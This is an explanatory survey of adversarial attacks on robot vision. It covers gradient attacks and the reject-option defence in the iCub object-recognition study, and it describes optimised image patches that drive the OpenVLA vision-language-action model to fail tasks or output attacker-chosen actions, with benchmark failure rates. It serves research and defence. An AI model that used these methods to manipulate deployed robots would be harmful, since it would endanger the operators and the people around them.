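# Adversarial manipulation of robot vision and the case for stable representations

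## How a robot turns camera images into movement, and what an attacker can alter

Many robots pass their camera images through a neural network to find objects, and in some, the network also determines the robot's movements. Adversarial manipulation of robot vision means deliberately altering those images, or the scene in front of the camera, so that the network gives a wrong output and the robot fails at its task or does something its operator did not ask for. An input altered this way is an *adversarial example*. The difference between the altered image and the original is the *perturbation*, and it can be too faint for a person to notice.

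Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear email filters with a few well-chosen changes that left the message readable. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to image recognition with altered photographs that looked the same as the originals but that deep networks misclassified. Later that year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation and a way to make such images that takes little computation. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, then studied the problem in robots, using the iCub humanoid as their test case.

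### From pixels to a label, or straight to an action

Suppose the camera photographs a mug on a table. In a robot with a separate recogniser, such as iCub, software crops the image to the object, which leaves 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. A pretrained network, the *encoder*, turns these into 4,096 numbers called features, which together form the *representation* of the image. For each object the robot has been trained to recognise, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features. The classifier with the highest score supplies the label, "mug". In this kind of design, a planner then receives the label, but not the pixels, and computes how to reach and grip the object. An attack on the recogniser therefore has to change the label to have any effect. If it does, the robot may handle the wrong object even though its planning and movement work correctly.

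In robotics, a *policy* is a function that maps what the robot observes to its next action, and it can do this without producing a label. Recent attack studies mostly concern *vision-language-action (VLA) models*, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. These studies often attack OpenVLA, an open model trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations and introduced in *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024).

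OpenVLA receives the image of the mug as 224 × 224 pixels, 150,528 numbers in all, together with an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate". Its encoder combines two vision networks, DINOv2 for low-level spatial information and SigLIP for more of the meaning. Each network divides the image into 256 squares and computes features for every square. Together they produce 2,176 numbers per square. A small network called the *projector* converts these into 4,096 numbers per square, the same format the language model uses for a word (the sizes are from *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026)). The language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, then processes these image tokens and the instruction as a single sequence.

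The resulting action consists of seven numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves along each axis, three set how far it turns about each axis, and one sets whether it opens or closes. Language models output tokens rather than quantities, so Kim and colleagues divided the range of each number into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. The part of a VLA model that produces the action is called the *action head*. In OpenVLA, it consists of the language model's ordinary output layer and a lookup from bin to number. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the computation starts again, about six times a second on one high-end graphics card. Engineers call this *closed-loop* operation because each action changes what the camera records next. OpenVLA uses only the current image, so it can't compare a strange image with earlier ones.

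Later models tend to keep this front end and replace the back end. OpenVLA-OFT (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) uses a separate four-layer network to output continuous numbers instead of tokens. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues attacked a version that outputs eight steps of movement at a time. Other models use diffusion decoders, which generate a smooth trajectory.

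The missing label matters for security in two ways. First, there is nothing between the pixels and the movement that a person or a second program could easily check, although some VLA models write out a plan or waypoints before they act, according to the overview in *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026). Second, an attacker has to consider how wrong the output is. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007. Pushing the output into the next bin would count as a success against a classifier, but here it barely moves the arm.

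### How much may the attacker change?

Without a limit on the perturbation $\delta$, the problem is trivial, since anyone can replace the photograph with a different one. Researchers usually impose one of two limits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The *l-infinity* size is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A limit of 1/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this limit by the precision of the sensor, arguing that a classifier should not respond to differences that the camera would have discarded.

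The *l2* size of a change is its straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An attacker limited by l2 size can still concentrate the change in a few values. If all 150,528 values in OpenVLA's input shift by 1/255, the l2 size is about 1.5. Changing only two values from 0 to 1 would stay within the same limit.

A *patch* alters only one region of the image. Its area is limited but its pixels can take any colour, so it is plainly visible. A typical patch in VLA studies measures 50 × 50 pixels, 5% of OpenVLA's input. It is a small change in a different sense from the other two, because it can leave everything the task requires in view. Wang and colleagues, for instance, placed their patch where it covered neither the objects nor the robot.

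### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the image and $y$ the correct output. A *loss* $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The general attack is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1.$$

This is an *untargeted* attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong output. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks an output, such as "no movement along this axis", and minimises the loss for that output instead. (Melis and colleagues call these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", because security researchers already use "targeted" for attacks on particular users or inputs.) Earlier researchers had mostly searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Melis and colleagues set a limit on the size of the perturbation and searched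 for the most damaging image within it. A tester can then raise the limit step by step and plot how recognition accuracy falls.

Why should a tiny $\epsilon$ be enough? The linear case makes it fairly clear. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and each value may change by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker does best by raising every pixel that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

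$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

For an image with 150,528 pixel values, weights that are all about 0.01 in size, and $\epsilon = 1/255$, changing one value shifts the score by roughly 0.00004. Changing every value in the direction that matches the sign of its weight shifts the score by 5.9, which could easily be the whole gap between two classes. If the attacker instead chooses each direction at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller, even though each value changes by the same amount. This advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels, which is a particular problem for vision.

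Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large $\epsilon$, but people can still read the digits, which are close to pure black and white. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the *gradient*, which measures how fast the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which engineers also use to train networks, computes the gradient in one pass. In this "fast gradient sign method", the attacker adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient to the image. It made a small nonlinear digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

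Their explanation, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, has held up less well than their method. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) show that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The arithmetic above still explains how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why trained networks fail.

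If the network bends, the gradient at the original image is only a local guide, and it makes sense to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is *projected gradient descent*, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents as the stronger, multi-step relative of the fast method:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

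Here $\alpha$ is the step length and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to its nearest edge. For example, a pixel might start at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel rises to 102 after one step and 108 after four. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the pixel to 106. Each step updates all pixels at once. Under an l2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion instead of clipping each value separately.

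The same procedure works on models that output actions instead of labels. To attack OpenVLA, the attacker computes a loss from the probabilities the model assigns to the action bins, then backpropagates through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. For a patch, the attacker updates only the pixels inside the patch and averages the loss over many recorded frames and random placements, so that one pattern works throughout a task. Computing the pattern in advance is also more practical, because a new attack on every frame would require backpropagating through seven billion parameters several times between actions.

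### What the attacker has to know

All of this requires gradients, and computing them requires a copy of the model. An attack with access to the victim's parameters is *white-box*. Biggio and Roli recommend it as a worst-case test because it bounds the damage that a less informed attacker could do. Such access is also plausible in practice, since anyone can download OpenVLA's weights and so have an exact copy of the model in any system that uses them unchanged.

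In a *black-box* attack, the attacker cannot access the model's parameters. The attacker can query the victim model and learn from its outputs, or build the adversarial example on a different model, the *surrogate*, and hope that it also works on the victim. If it does, the attack is said to *transfer*. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example knowing that a company has fine-tuned OpenVLA but lacking the fine-tuned version. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker always knows at least what the system is for and that its inputs are pixels.

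The attacker's knowledge of the scene matters as well as their knowledge of the model. An attacker who optimises a patch on recordings of the whole task has seen more than a visitor to the site would. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker gets only the opening frames, and Wang and colleagues' attacks do worse when there are few of them.

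### Where the alteration enters

An attacker can do the most by altering the digital image stream between the camera and the model. Someone who can write to this stream can set every pixel exactly and use perturbations far too faint to survive printing. To do so, they must first break into the robot's computer, its network link or the camera's software, and an intruder with that access may be able to falsify the motor commands directly. Attacks on the stream are therefore perhaps more useful for measuring how fragile the model is than for predicting what criminals will do. Wu and colleagues study this kind of attack and explicitly exclude printed patches. Their patch stays at a fixed position in the images from both the room camera and the camera on the robot's wrist, which a single printed sheet could not do while the arm moves.

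An attacker needs no computer access to place an object or a print in the scene, only a chance to put it in view and have it stay there. But the attacker loses fine control. The pattern has to work at changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, and in colours that a printer can reproduce, and the attacker can't revise it during the task. Wang and colleagues prepare for some of this variation by randomly shearing and rotating the patch during optimisation.

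An attacker can also target the camera itself, for instance by shining a light into the lens or sticking a translucent film over it. The light requires a line of sight to the camera, the film requires brief physical access, and the optics limit which patterns can reach the image. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues test attacks on the camera.

### Counting failures

Most of the numbers on VLA attacks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out household-style tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial, Object and Goal are named for what varies between their tasks, and Long has tasks that take many steps. The usual measure is the *failure rate*, the share of attempts in which the robot does not complete the task. Wang and colleagues made 50 attempts at each task and counted running out of time as a failure. The table below gives their results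 for OpenVLA, with their strongest patch in the last column.

| LIBERO suite | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 28.8% | 100% |
| Object | 11.6% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 21.0% | 100% |
| Long | 46.3% | 48.4% | 100% |
| Average | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% |

The middle columns are the controls, and evaluating an attack requires both. Without the no-patch runs, a reader would blame the attacker for the 46.3% of Long attempts that OpenVLA fails with no patch present. The random patch is needed because any unfamiliar rectangle hides part of the scene and makes the image unlike the training data, which on Spatial was enough to nearly double the failure rate. An attack that raised the Spatial failure rate from 15% to 29% would look successful next to the no-patch figure, even though it did no more than coloured static does. For a fair comparison,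 the random patch should differ from the real one only in content. Wu and colleagues keep the size and position the same and change only the pixels.

Noise over the whole image can do much more harm than a random patch. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), Gaussian noise led to failure in 48% of attempts on average, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, led to failure in 85%. An optimised patch on the robot's arm led to failure in 100%. These results are consistent with the coin-flip calculation above, which concerns changes of 1/255, because salt-and-pepper noise changes pixels by up to the full range.

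The models in different studies also fail at different rates without an attack. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, attacked a version of OpenVLA-OFT that normally fails less than 2% of LIBERO tasks, so a failure rate of 25% would be a large increase for that model but almost no increase for the original OpenVLA. They made 10 attempts per task, compared with 50 by Wang and colleagues, and with so few attempts, differences of a few percentage points may well be due to chance. When they tried one older patch on π0, a VLA model with a different design, the success rate rose from 92% to 93.5%.

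## Why tiny image changes fooled the iCub robot's object recognition

iCub learns to recognise objects from a person. The teacher holds up a cup, names it aloud and turns it in front of the robot for about 20 seconds, while the robot tracks the movement and crops the cup out of each frame. If the robot later gives the wrong name, the teacher corrects it and the robot updates what it has learned. Retraining a deep network every time this happens would take far more computing power than the robot has. Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching iCub to recognize objects using deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left its parameters fixed and trained only a light classifier on its output.

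Melis and colleagues attacked this arrangement. The 4,096 features come from fc7, the network's penultimate layer. Each object has its own classifier, which learns to separate that object from all the others (a *one-versus-all* scheme). These classifiers are support vector machines (SVMs), which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of examples.

Pasquale and colleagues wrote that a simple classifier is enough if the representation is "good", meaning that its features differ between objects but stay the same under changes that don't affect an object's identity. The attack tests whether the features stay the same under such changes.

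The images came from iCubWorld28, which Pasquale's group had recorded through the robot's own cameras on four days. It contains 28 objects, four each of seven kinds such as cups, plates and laundry detergents. Because the robot has trouble telling one cup from another, Melis's group also used iCubWorld7, a subset with one object of each kind. For the attacks they took 100 images per object, or 2,800 from the larger set and 700 from the smaller, and the same number again for testing.

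The recogniser made many mistakes even without an attack. Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier on 100 images per object from the first day. It named 67.7% of that day's test images correctly, but only 37.2% of those from the third day. *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets*, their longer account of the system, reports these results. They suggest that the features already shifted a good deal with whatever had changed between sessions.

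### The score the attacker pushes down

Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that the classifier for object $k$ gives to image $x$. The attack of Melis and colleagues is built on one quantity, the score of a chosen object minus the score of its best rival:

$$\Omega(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x).$$

Suppose an image of detergent scores 0.8 for "detergent", −0.3 for "cup" and −0.6 for "plate". In the error-generic version, $k$ is the true object, so $\Omega$ starts at 0.8 − (−0.3) = 1.1 and the attacker lowers it. Once $\Omega$ falls below zero, another object has the highest score. In the error-specific version, $k$ is the object the attacker wants the robot to see. If $k$ is the plate, $\Omega$ starts at −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 and the attacker raises it.

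The attack continues until $\Omega$ stops changing, even after the label has switched. It therefore tends to end with an image that the recogniser misclassifies with high confidence, which matters for the defence.

To find out which pixels to change, the attacker needs the gradient of each score. The chain rule splits it into two factors, with $z$ standing for the features:

$$\nabla f_i(x) = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

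The factor $\partial f_i / \partial z$ belongs to the classifier and has 4,096 entries. For a linear classifier, these entries are the weights, so the difference between the cup's weights and the detergent's weights is the direction the features have to move. The factor $\partial z / \partial x$ belongs to the encoder and describes how each feature responds to each of the 49,152 pixel values. It has about 201 million entries, but backpropagation computes the product of the two factors without writing them all out.

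An attacker could download the encoder, which was public and stayed the same whatever the teacher taught the robot. Only the small classifier on top was specific to one iCub. Melis and colleagues assumed the attacker had full access to both parts. They added that a classifier without a usable gradient, such as a decision tree, would not stop the attack, since the attacker can use a differentiable surrogate instead.

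The attacker then takes projected gradient steps, keeping the l2 distance from the original image within a limit, $d_{\max}$. Each pixel value also has a lower and an upper bound, normally 0 and 255. The attacker can stop a pixel from changing by setting both bounds to its original value. The researchers simulated a sticker by freezing every pixel outside the detergent bottle's label in this way.

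### How much change it took

Melis and colleagues plotted accuracy against $d_{\max}$ for a linear SVM and for an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. Accuracy fell at a similar rate for both, so the curved boundaries gave no real protection.

To interpret the distances in these plots, we have to convert them into changes per pixel value, which requires knowing the pixel scale. The paper mentions only in passing that the scale is 0 to 255, but the plots confirm it. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, two images of this size could be at most √49,152 ≈ 222 apart, but the plots continue to 250. Dividing a distance by 222 gives the average (root mean square) change per value in grey levels. The visibility threshold in the table is from Biggio and Roli, who republished the iCub results.

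| l2 distance | Average change, in grey levels of 255 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | Used for the feature measurement below |
| 100 | 0.45 | Example detergent still recognised |
| 150–200 | 0.7–0.9 | Changes begin to be barely visible |
| 250 | 1.1 | Example detergent labelled as a cup |

(The example images in the paper are plotted at more than 200 pixels across. If the attack ran on images of that size, the averages would be at least a third smaller.)

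A change of about one grey level per value was enough to switch this detergent's label. The smallest change shown as evading detection is 290. Since the label had already switched at 250, the 290 presumably refers to getting past the defence as well, although the caption doesn't make this clear.

When the attack could change only the bottle's label, the smallest successful perturbation measured 2,226, nearly eight times the size of the one that could change every pixel. If the label filled a tenth of the picture, its pixel values would have changed by about 32 grey levels on average, which a person would notice. Melis and colleagues accept the more visible change because someone could print the altered label and stick it on a real bottle.

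### Rejecting what looks like nothing known

Their defence leaves the encoder alone and changes only the classifier. It relies on a property of the RBF kernel. For each object, the score is a sum over stored training images,

$$f_k(z) = \sum_i c_i\, e^{-\gamma \|z - z_i\|^2} + b,$$

where $z_i$ are the features of training image $i$, $c_i$ is positive for images of object $k$ and negative for the rest, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Far from every training image all the exponentials shrink to almost nothing, and what remains is the constant $b$. If $b$ is negative, an image unlike anything in the training data gets a negative score for every object. A linear classifier behaves quite differently there, because its score keeps growing as the features move further along its weights, even where it has never had an example.

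With the *reject option*, the robot accepts the highest-scoring label only if its score is above zero. Otherwise it treats the image as adversarial or as a new object, and can ask the teacher. Raising the threshold makes the robot reject more altered images, but also more unaltered ones.

Whether the reject option can catch an adversarial image depends on where the attack has moved the image's features. It can catch *blind-spot* examples, whose features lie far from all the training data, in a region that the classifier happens to assign to some object. Such regions exist because, as Biggio and Roli explain, a classifier can assign empty space to any class during training with hardly any increase in its loss. *Indistinguishable* examples have features that lie among those of a different object. If an altered image of detergent has the features of a cup, a classifier that rejects it will also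 reject cups. Melis and colleagues therefore treat blind spots as a fault of the classifier and indistinguishable examples as a fault of the representation.

An attack that stops just across the boundary often leaves the image in a blind spot, which makes this kind of defence look more effective than it is. The iCub attack pushes the image further past the boundary.

With the reject option, accuracy fell more slowly in most of the tests. A stricter threshold, set so that each classifier would miss 5% more of the genuine images of its own object, slowed the fall considerably more. But the protection failed as the perturbation grew, and Biggio and Roli, who both worked on the iCub study, later described the mechanism as effective only for small perturbations. With larger ones, the image's features become indistinguishable from the target's, even though the image still looks nothing like the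 target.

At small perturbations, the accuracy of the defended recogniser went up. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images land in blind spots at once and the robot rejects them. Part of the rise may instead come from how rejections were scored. The 2017 study doesn't spell out its scoring rule, but members of the same group tested the reject option again in Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, where they counted a rejection as an error when there was no attack and as a correct answer when there was one. If the 2017 study used the same rule, a recogniser that always rejects 10% of images would gain ten percentage points as soon as the perturbation was larger than zero, without behaving any differently.

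Rejecting an input may count as a success for iCub, since a teacher is there to identify the object, but a robot working alone would have failed to recognise it.

### Was the attack built to beat the defence?

The attack's objective compares the defended classifier's scores with each other but does not include the rejection threshold of zero. An attack could push the true object's score down to −2 while the best rival reaches only −0.1. That gives $\Omega$ = −1.9, an excellent result under this objective, but the robot rejects the image because both scores are below zero. An attacker who knew about the threshold would also require the rival's score to exceed it.

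Sotgiu and colleagues describe their own attack as aware of the defence. Its objective is nearly the same as the iCub attack's, but it explicitly excludes the rejection class from the competing classes, and the attack uses a variable step size to escape dead ends. They tested it on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with thresholds that rejected 10% of unaltered images. As with the iCub, the network with the reject option did better than an undefended one but failed at larger perturbations, as the altered images became indistinguishable from the training data.

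Sotgiu's group also proposed a version that examines several layers of the network, but tested it with a weak attack. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), the attack followed raw gradients and could drift into regions where they no longer help to improve the objective. The same could have happened in the 2017 iCub experiment, because Melis's algorithm also steps along the raw gradient and stops when $\Omega$ stops changing. An RBF score is nearly flat far from the data, so an attack that reached such a region may have stalled there and been counted as a success for the defence. Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment to check. Both problems would make the reject option look stronger than it is, so they don't weaken the conclusion that it is insufficient.

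### A hundred times further in feature space

To find the cause, Melis and colleagues examined the encoder separately from the classifier. They altered each training image once with random noise and once with adversarial noise, both scaled to an l2 distance of exactly 10 from the original, and measured how far the features moved. Random noise moved them by 0.022 on average (standard deviation 0.002). Adversarial noise moved them by 2.386 on average (standard deviation 0.386), about 108 times as far.

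The number of pixels explains part of the factor of 108, as in the linear case described earlier. For a single weighted sum of 49,152 values under an l2 limit, the best direction changes the sum about √49,152 ≈ 222 times as much as a typical random one. But the encoder produces 4,096 numbers. If it were linear and responded equally strongly to 4,096 independent directions in the image, the best direction would change its output only √(49,152/4,096) ≈ 3.5 times as much as a random one.

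The measured ratio is much closer to the single-sum case, so the encoder's sensitivity is concentrated in very few directions. If we treat the encoder as linear over this short distance, the one adversarial direction accounts for about a quarter of its total squared response (108²/49,152 ≈ 0.24). The encoder is not really linear, so this figure is only rough. The concentration explains why a robot can seem robust when tested with random noise, because the noise is spread over tens of thousands of directions, nearly all of which barely affect the encoder's output.

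The 2.386 is probably also an underestimate of the worst case. The attack was designed to change the classifier's scores, and one aimed directly at moving the features could presumably move them further.

It is less clear that 2.386 is a large shift in the features. Melis and colleagues infer that images lie very close to the decision boundary in the adversarial direction, but they don't report how far apart the features of a cup and a detergent normally are. The kernel allows a partial check. At the largest $\gamma$ they considered, 0.01, a shift of 2.386 reduces the similarity between an image and its altered copy from 1 to about 0.94, assuming that the classifier and the measurement used the same feature scale. Smaller values of $\gamma$ give a smaller drop. At a distance of 10, then, most images had probably not reached another object's features, which fits with the example detergent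 still being recognised at 100. The measurement shows that the encoder is far more sensitive in some directions than in others, but not that a perturbation of size 10 fools the robot.

An ordinary 8-bit image records only whole grey levels, so it can't store a change of 0.045 levels per value. If the perturbation were spread evenly, rounding would restore the original image exactly. Rounding would also completely remove random noise of this size. Real adversarial noise is uneven, but the squares of all the changes have to add up to 100, so at most 400 of the 49,152 values (under 1%) can change by the half level or more needed to survive rounding.

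The comparison therefore describes the encoder as a mathematical function, and nobody could carry out that particular attack by feeding the robot normal image files. Rounding to whole grey levels would distort the perturbations that changed labels but not erase them, because at a distance of 250 the average change is above one grey level. Melis and colleagues don't report whether they rounded their images.

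### The argument for a stable representation

From these results, they concluded that securing robot vision requires training the encoder so that small changes to the image produce small changes in the features. The classifier receives only the encoder's features, so once an attacker can give a detergent the features of a cup, no adjustment to the classifier will separate the two. A better reject option only makes the attack harder. They appear to have been the first to make this argument for robots.

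The researchers suggested two ways to do this but tested neither. One was *stability training*, which at the time had been tried only on small image distortions. The other was to enforce a minimum margin between classes by changing the network's activation functions, possibly with a different penalty during training.

If two images have identical features, any function of those features gives the same output for both. The evidence that the attack made the features match is indirect. Melis and colleagues don't report the distance from the adversarial features to those of the nearest real cup. Because the reject option stopped catching the adversarial examples, they infer that the examples had become indistinguishable from real cups. That inference is reasonable, but a reject threshold that was too lenient would produce much the same result.

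The argument for retraining the encoder also assumes that the classifier receives only the fc7 features. Sotgiu and colleagues relaxed that assumption by letting the reject option use other layers of the same fixed network, where an altered image might still look odd. This improved accuracy under attack only slightly, and in the test whose attack later proved weak. Other detectors need to be judged on their own results. A few months after the iCub study, Biggio and Roli restated its position more generally. They argued that features need to be robust to manipulation as well as useful for telling classes apart, and that fixing this means retraining or redesigning the deeper layers.

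### What the study left out

All the attacks used one encoder, CaffeNet, which follows a design from 2012. Melis and colleagues describe the instability as a general problem of deep networks, but they rely on other people's work for that claim, and their factor of 108 applies only to CaffeNet.

The attacks on the iCub's recogniser also altered only one stored image at a time. The robot can instead watch an object for a few seconds and choose the most frequent label across up to 50 frames. Pasquale and colleagues calculated that a majority vote over 21 independent frames would raise a recogniser's accuracy from 70% to 97%. But voting lowers accuracy if an attack causes errors in most frames. By the same formula, a single-frame accuracy of 30% would fall to about 3%. Real frames aren't independent, so both figures are too extreme, but voting still helps only against an alteration that fails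 from most angles. Nobody had tested the detergent label from more than one angle.

Melis and colleagues did not print the altered image or build a physical object. They cited other researchers' results with printed images and with patterned glasses that fooled face recognition. Their own experiments tested only the labels the system assigned, and the robot's arm never moved. They argued that a robot's mistakes could do more harm than mistakes by software because a robot shares physical space with people.

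## How a wrong reading of the image becomes a wrong movement

The iCub attacks produced a wrong label. If a network's output moves the robot directly, the attacker has to cause a movement that spoils the task. One wrong output may not be enough, because the camera takes another picture a moment later and the robot can still correct itself.

### Early attacks on policies

The first attacks on policies targeted video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies that played four Atari games from the screen image. The policies had been trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the game score as the reward. A game frame has no correct label, so the attackers treated the policy's own preferred action as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to make it less likely. Changing each pixel by at most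 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. When the attackers instead changed a few pixels strongly, the best perturbation in Pong added a fake ball below the real one. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study, reports a similar weakness in a Pong-playing policy.

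Robot arms more often learn by imitating human demonstrations. One common design, the *diffusion policy*, starts from random numbers and removes the noise in many small steps until a short sequence of movements remains, with the camera image guiding every step. An attack that backpropagates through the whole chain takes a lot of computation. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, avoided this by attacking one randomly chosen step at a time. They added noise to a good movement and searched for an image perturbation that made the network misjudge that noise.

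Their results in simulation depended heavily on the task. In Square, where the arm fits a square nut over a peg, applying one fixed perturbation to all frames cut the success rate from 92% to 0%, while random noise cut it only to 82%. In Lift, where the arm only has to pick up a block, a fixed perturbation left the success rate at 94%, but computing a new perturbation for every frame cut it to 2%. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) reports a similar contrast between tasks. With a single perturbation optimised against it, a diffusion policy still succeeded in 97% of attempts at Lift but in none at moving a can, a task it completed 99% of the time under random noise. An easy task seems to leave the robot enough margin for error to succeed despite a constant disturbance.

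*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) observes in its survey of earlier attacks that most aimed at disruption. The attacker made the robot fail without choosing what it did instead.

### Making the action wrong by more than one bin

OpenVLA's adjacent action bins are about 0.007 apart, so shifting a prediction by one bin barely moves the arm. But an attack borrowed from image classification counts every wrong bin as an equal success. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote three objectives that account for the bins' positions.

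One aims for the largest deviation. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value for movement along the x axis is 0.2. The lower end of the range is 1.2 away and the upper end 0.8 away, so the attacker aims for −1. The robot executes the most probable bin, but that choice jumps from one bin to another and gives no useful gradient. The attacker instead averages all the bin values $v_b$, weighted by the model's probabilities $p_b$, and minimises the squared distance from this average to the far end:

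$$L = \Big(\sum_b p_b v_b - a_{\text{far}}\Big)^2.$$

If the model gives 60% to the bin at 0.2 and 40% to a bin at −0.6, the average is −0.12. The arm still moves by 0.2, because that bin remains the most probable. But shifting any probability towards −1 lowers the loss, so the optimisation can make progress before the movement changes.

Another objective aims for the wrong direction. It treats the three position numbers as an arrow, $p$ for the correct movement and $p'$ for the attacked one, and minimises

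$$0.8\,\cos(p', p) + \frac{0.2}{\|p' - p\|}.$$

The cosine is lowest when the two movements point in opposite directions, and the fraction is small when their endpoints are far apart. If the correct movement is 0.3 along x, an attacked movement of 0.3 along y scores 0.47 and one of 0.3 backwards along x scores −0.47. The optimisation lowers this score, so it pushes towards the reversal.

The remaining objective lets the attacker choose the action by raising the probability of a particular bin, using the same loss as a targeted attack on a classifier. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues chose zero, which stops the arm from moving along or turning about the attacked axis.

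To measure the effect on single actions, they introduced the *normalised action discrepancy* (NAD). For each attacked number, it divides the deviation by the largest deviation possible from the correct value, and then averages over the attacked numbers:

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|a'_j - a_j|}{m_j}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the correct value, $a'_j$ is the value under attack, and $m_j$ is the distance from $a_j$ to the farther end of the range. If the correct value is again 0.2 and the patch changes it to −0.4, the deviation is 0.6 out of a possible 1.2, or 50%. A shift to the next bin is a deviation of about 0.6%.

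### What the patches did in simulation

Wang and colleagues optimised these patches against the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Long suite. They then used the patches on all four suites, each with its own fine-tuned version of the model. The table gives average failure rates. In the last row, the attacker chose zero for all three position numbers.

| Attack | Numbers attacked | NAD | Average failure rate |
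|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 23.5% |
| Random patch | – | – | 28.3% |
| Borrowed classifier attack | x | 14.1% | 99.8% |
| Borrowed classifier attack | x, y, z | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| Largest deviation | x | 21.0% | 99.8% |
| Largest deviation | x, y, z | 17.9% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | x, y, z | 14.5% | 89.7% |
| Chosen action (zero) | x, y, z | – | 100% |

The random patch accounts for about five percentage points of the failures, so the content of the optimised patches matters. In the table, the borrowed classifier attack made the robot fail almost every time even though it ignores how far apart the bins are, which weakens part of the argument for special objectives. The new objectives did better than the classifier attack when the patches were made using the base OpenVLA model and real-robot recordings. On the Object suite, the largest-deviation patch for x then caused failure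 in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 60.8% for the classifier attack.

NAD predicts failure poorly. On the same three numbers, the wrong-direction patch produced a larger discrepancy than the classifier attack but fewer failures. Wang and colleagues computed NAD on recorded frames, so it does not reflect whether a deviation comes at a harmless moment or just as the gripper closes. They also compared the output with the demonstrated action and gave no NAD for the unpatched model, so each figure includes an unknown amount of ordinary prediction error.

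(With a physical arm, the largest-deviation patch caused failure in 43% of attempts.)

Patches that forced a single action value to zero made the robot fail most of the time. Average failure rates were above 99% for each of the three directions of movement, 98.2% for rotation about y, 93.2% for rotation about z and 87.4% for the gripper, but only 67.6% for rotation about x. Wang and colleagues explain that the task often doesn't need this last rotation. To pick up a bowl, for example, the gripper does not have to turn about the x axis, so the correct value is already close to zero and forcing it to zero changes little.

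This explains why some attempts still succeeded, but not the whole pattern. All three rotations were redundant in the analysed bowl task, yet the patches against the other two rotations caused far more failures overall. The patch against rotation about x did the most damage on Spatial, the suite where the robot moves a bowl. It caused 94% of attempts to fail there, compared with 37.4% on Object. A patch aimed at one number probably disturbs the other six, because all seven come from the same altered features and the objective doesn't keep the others steady.

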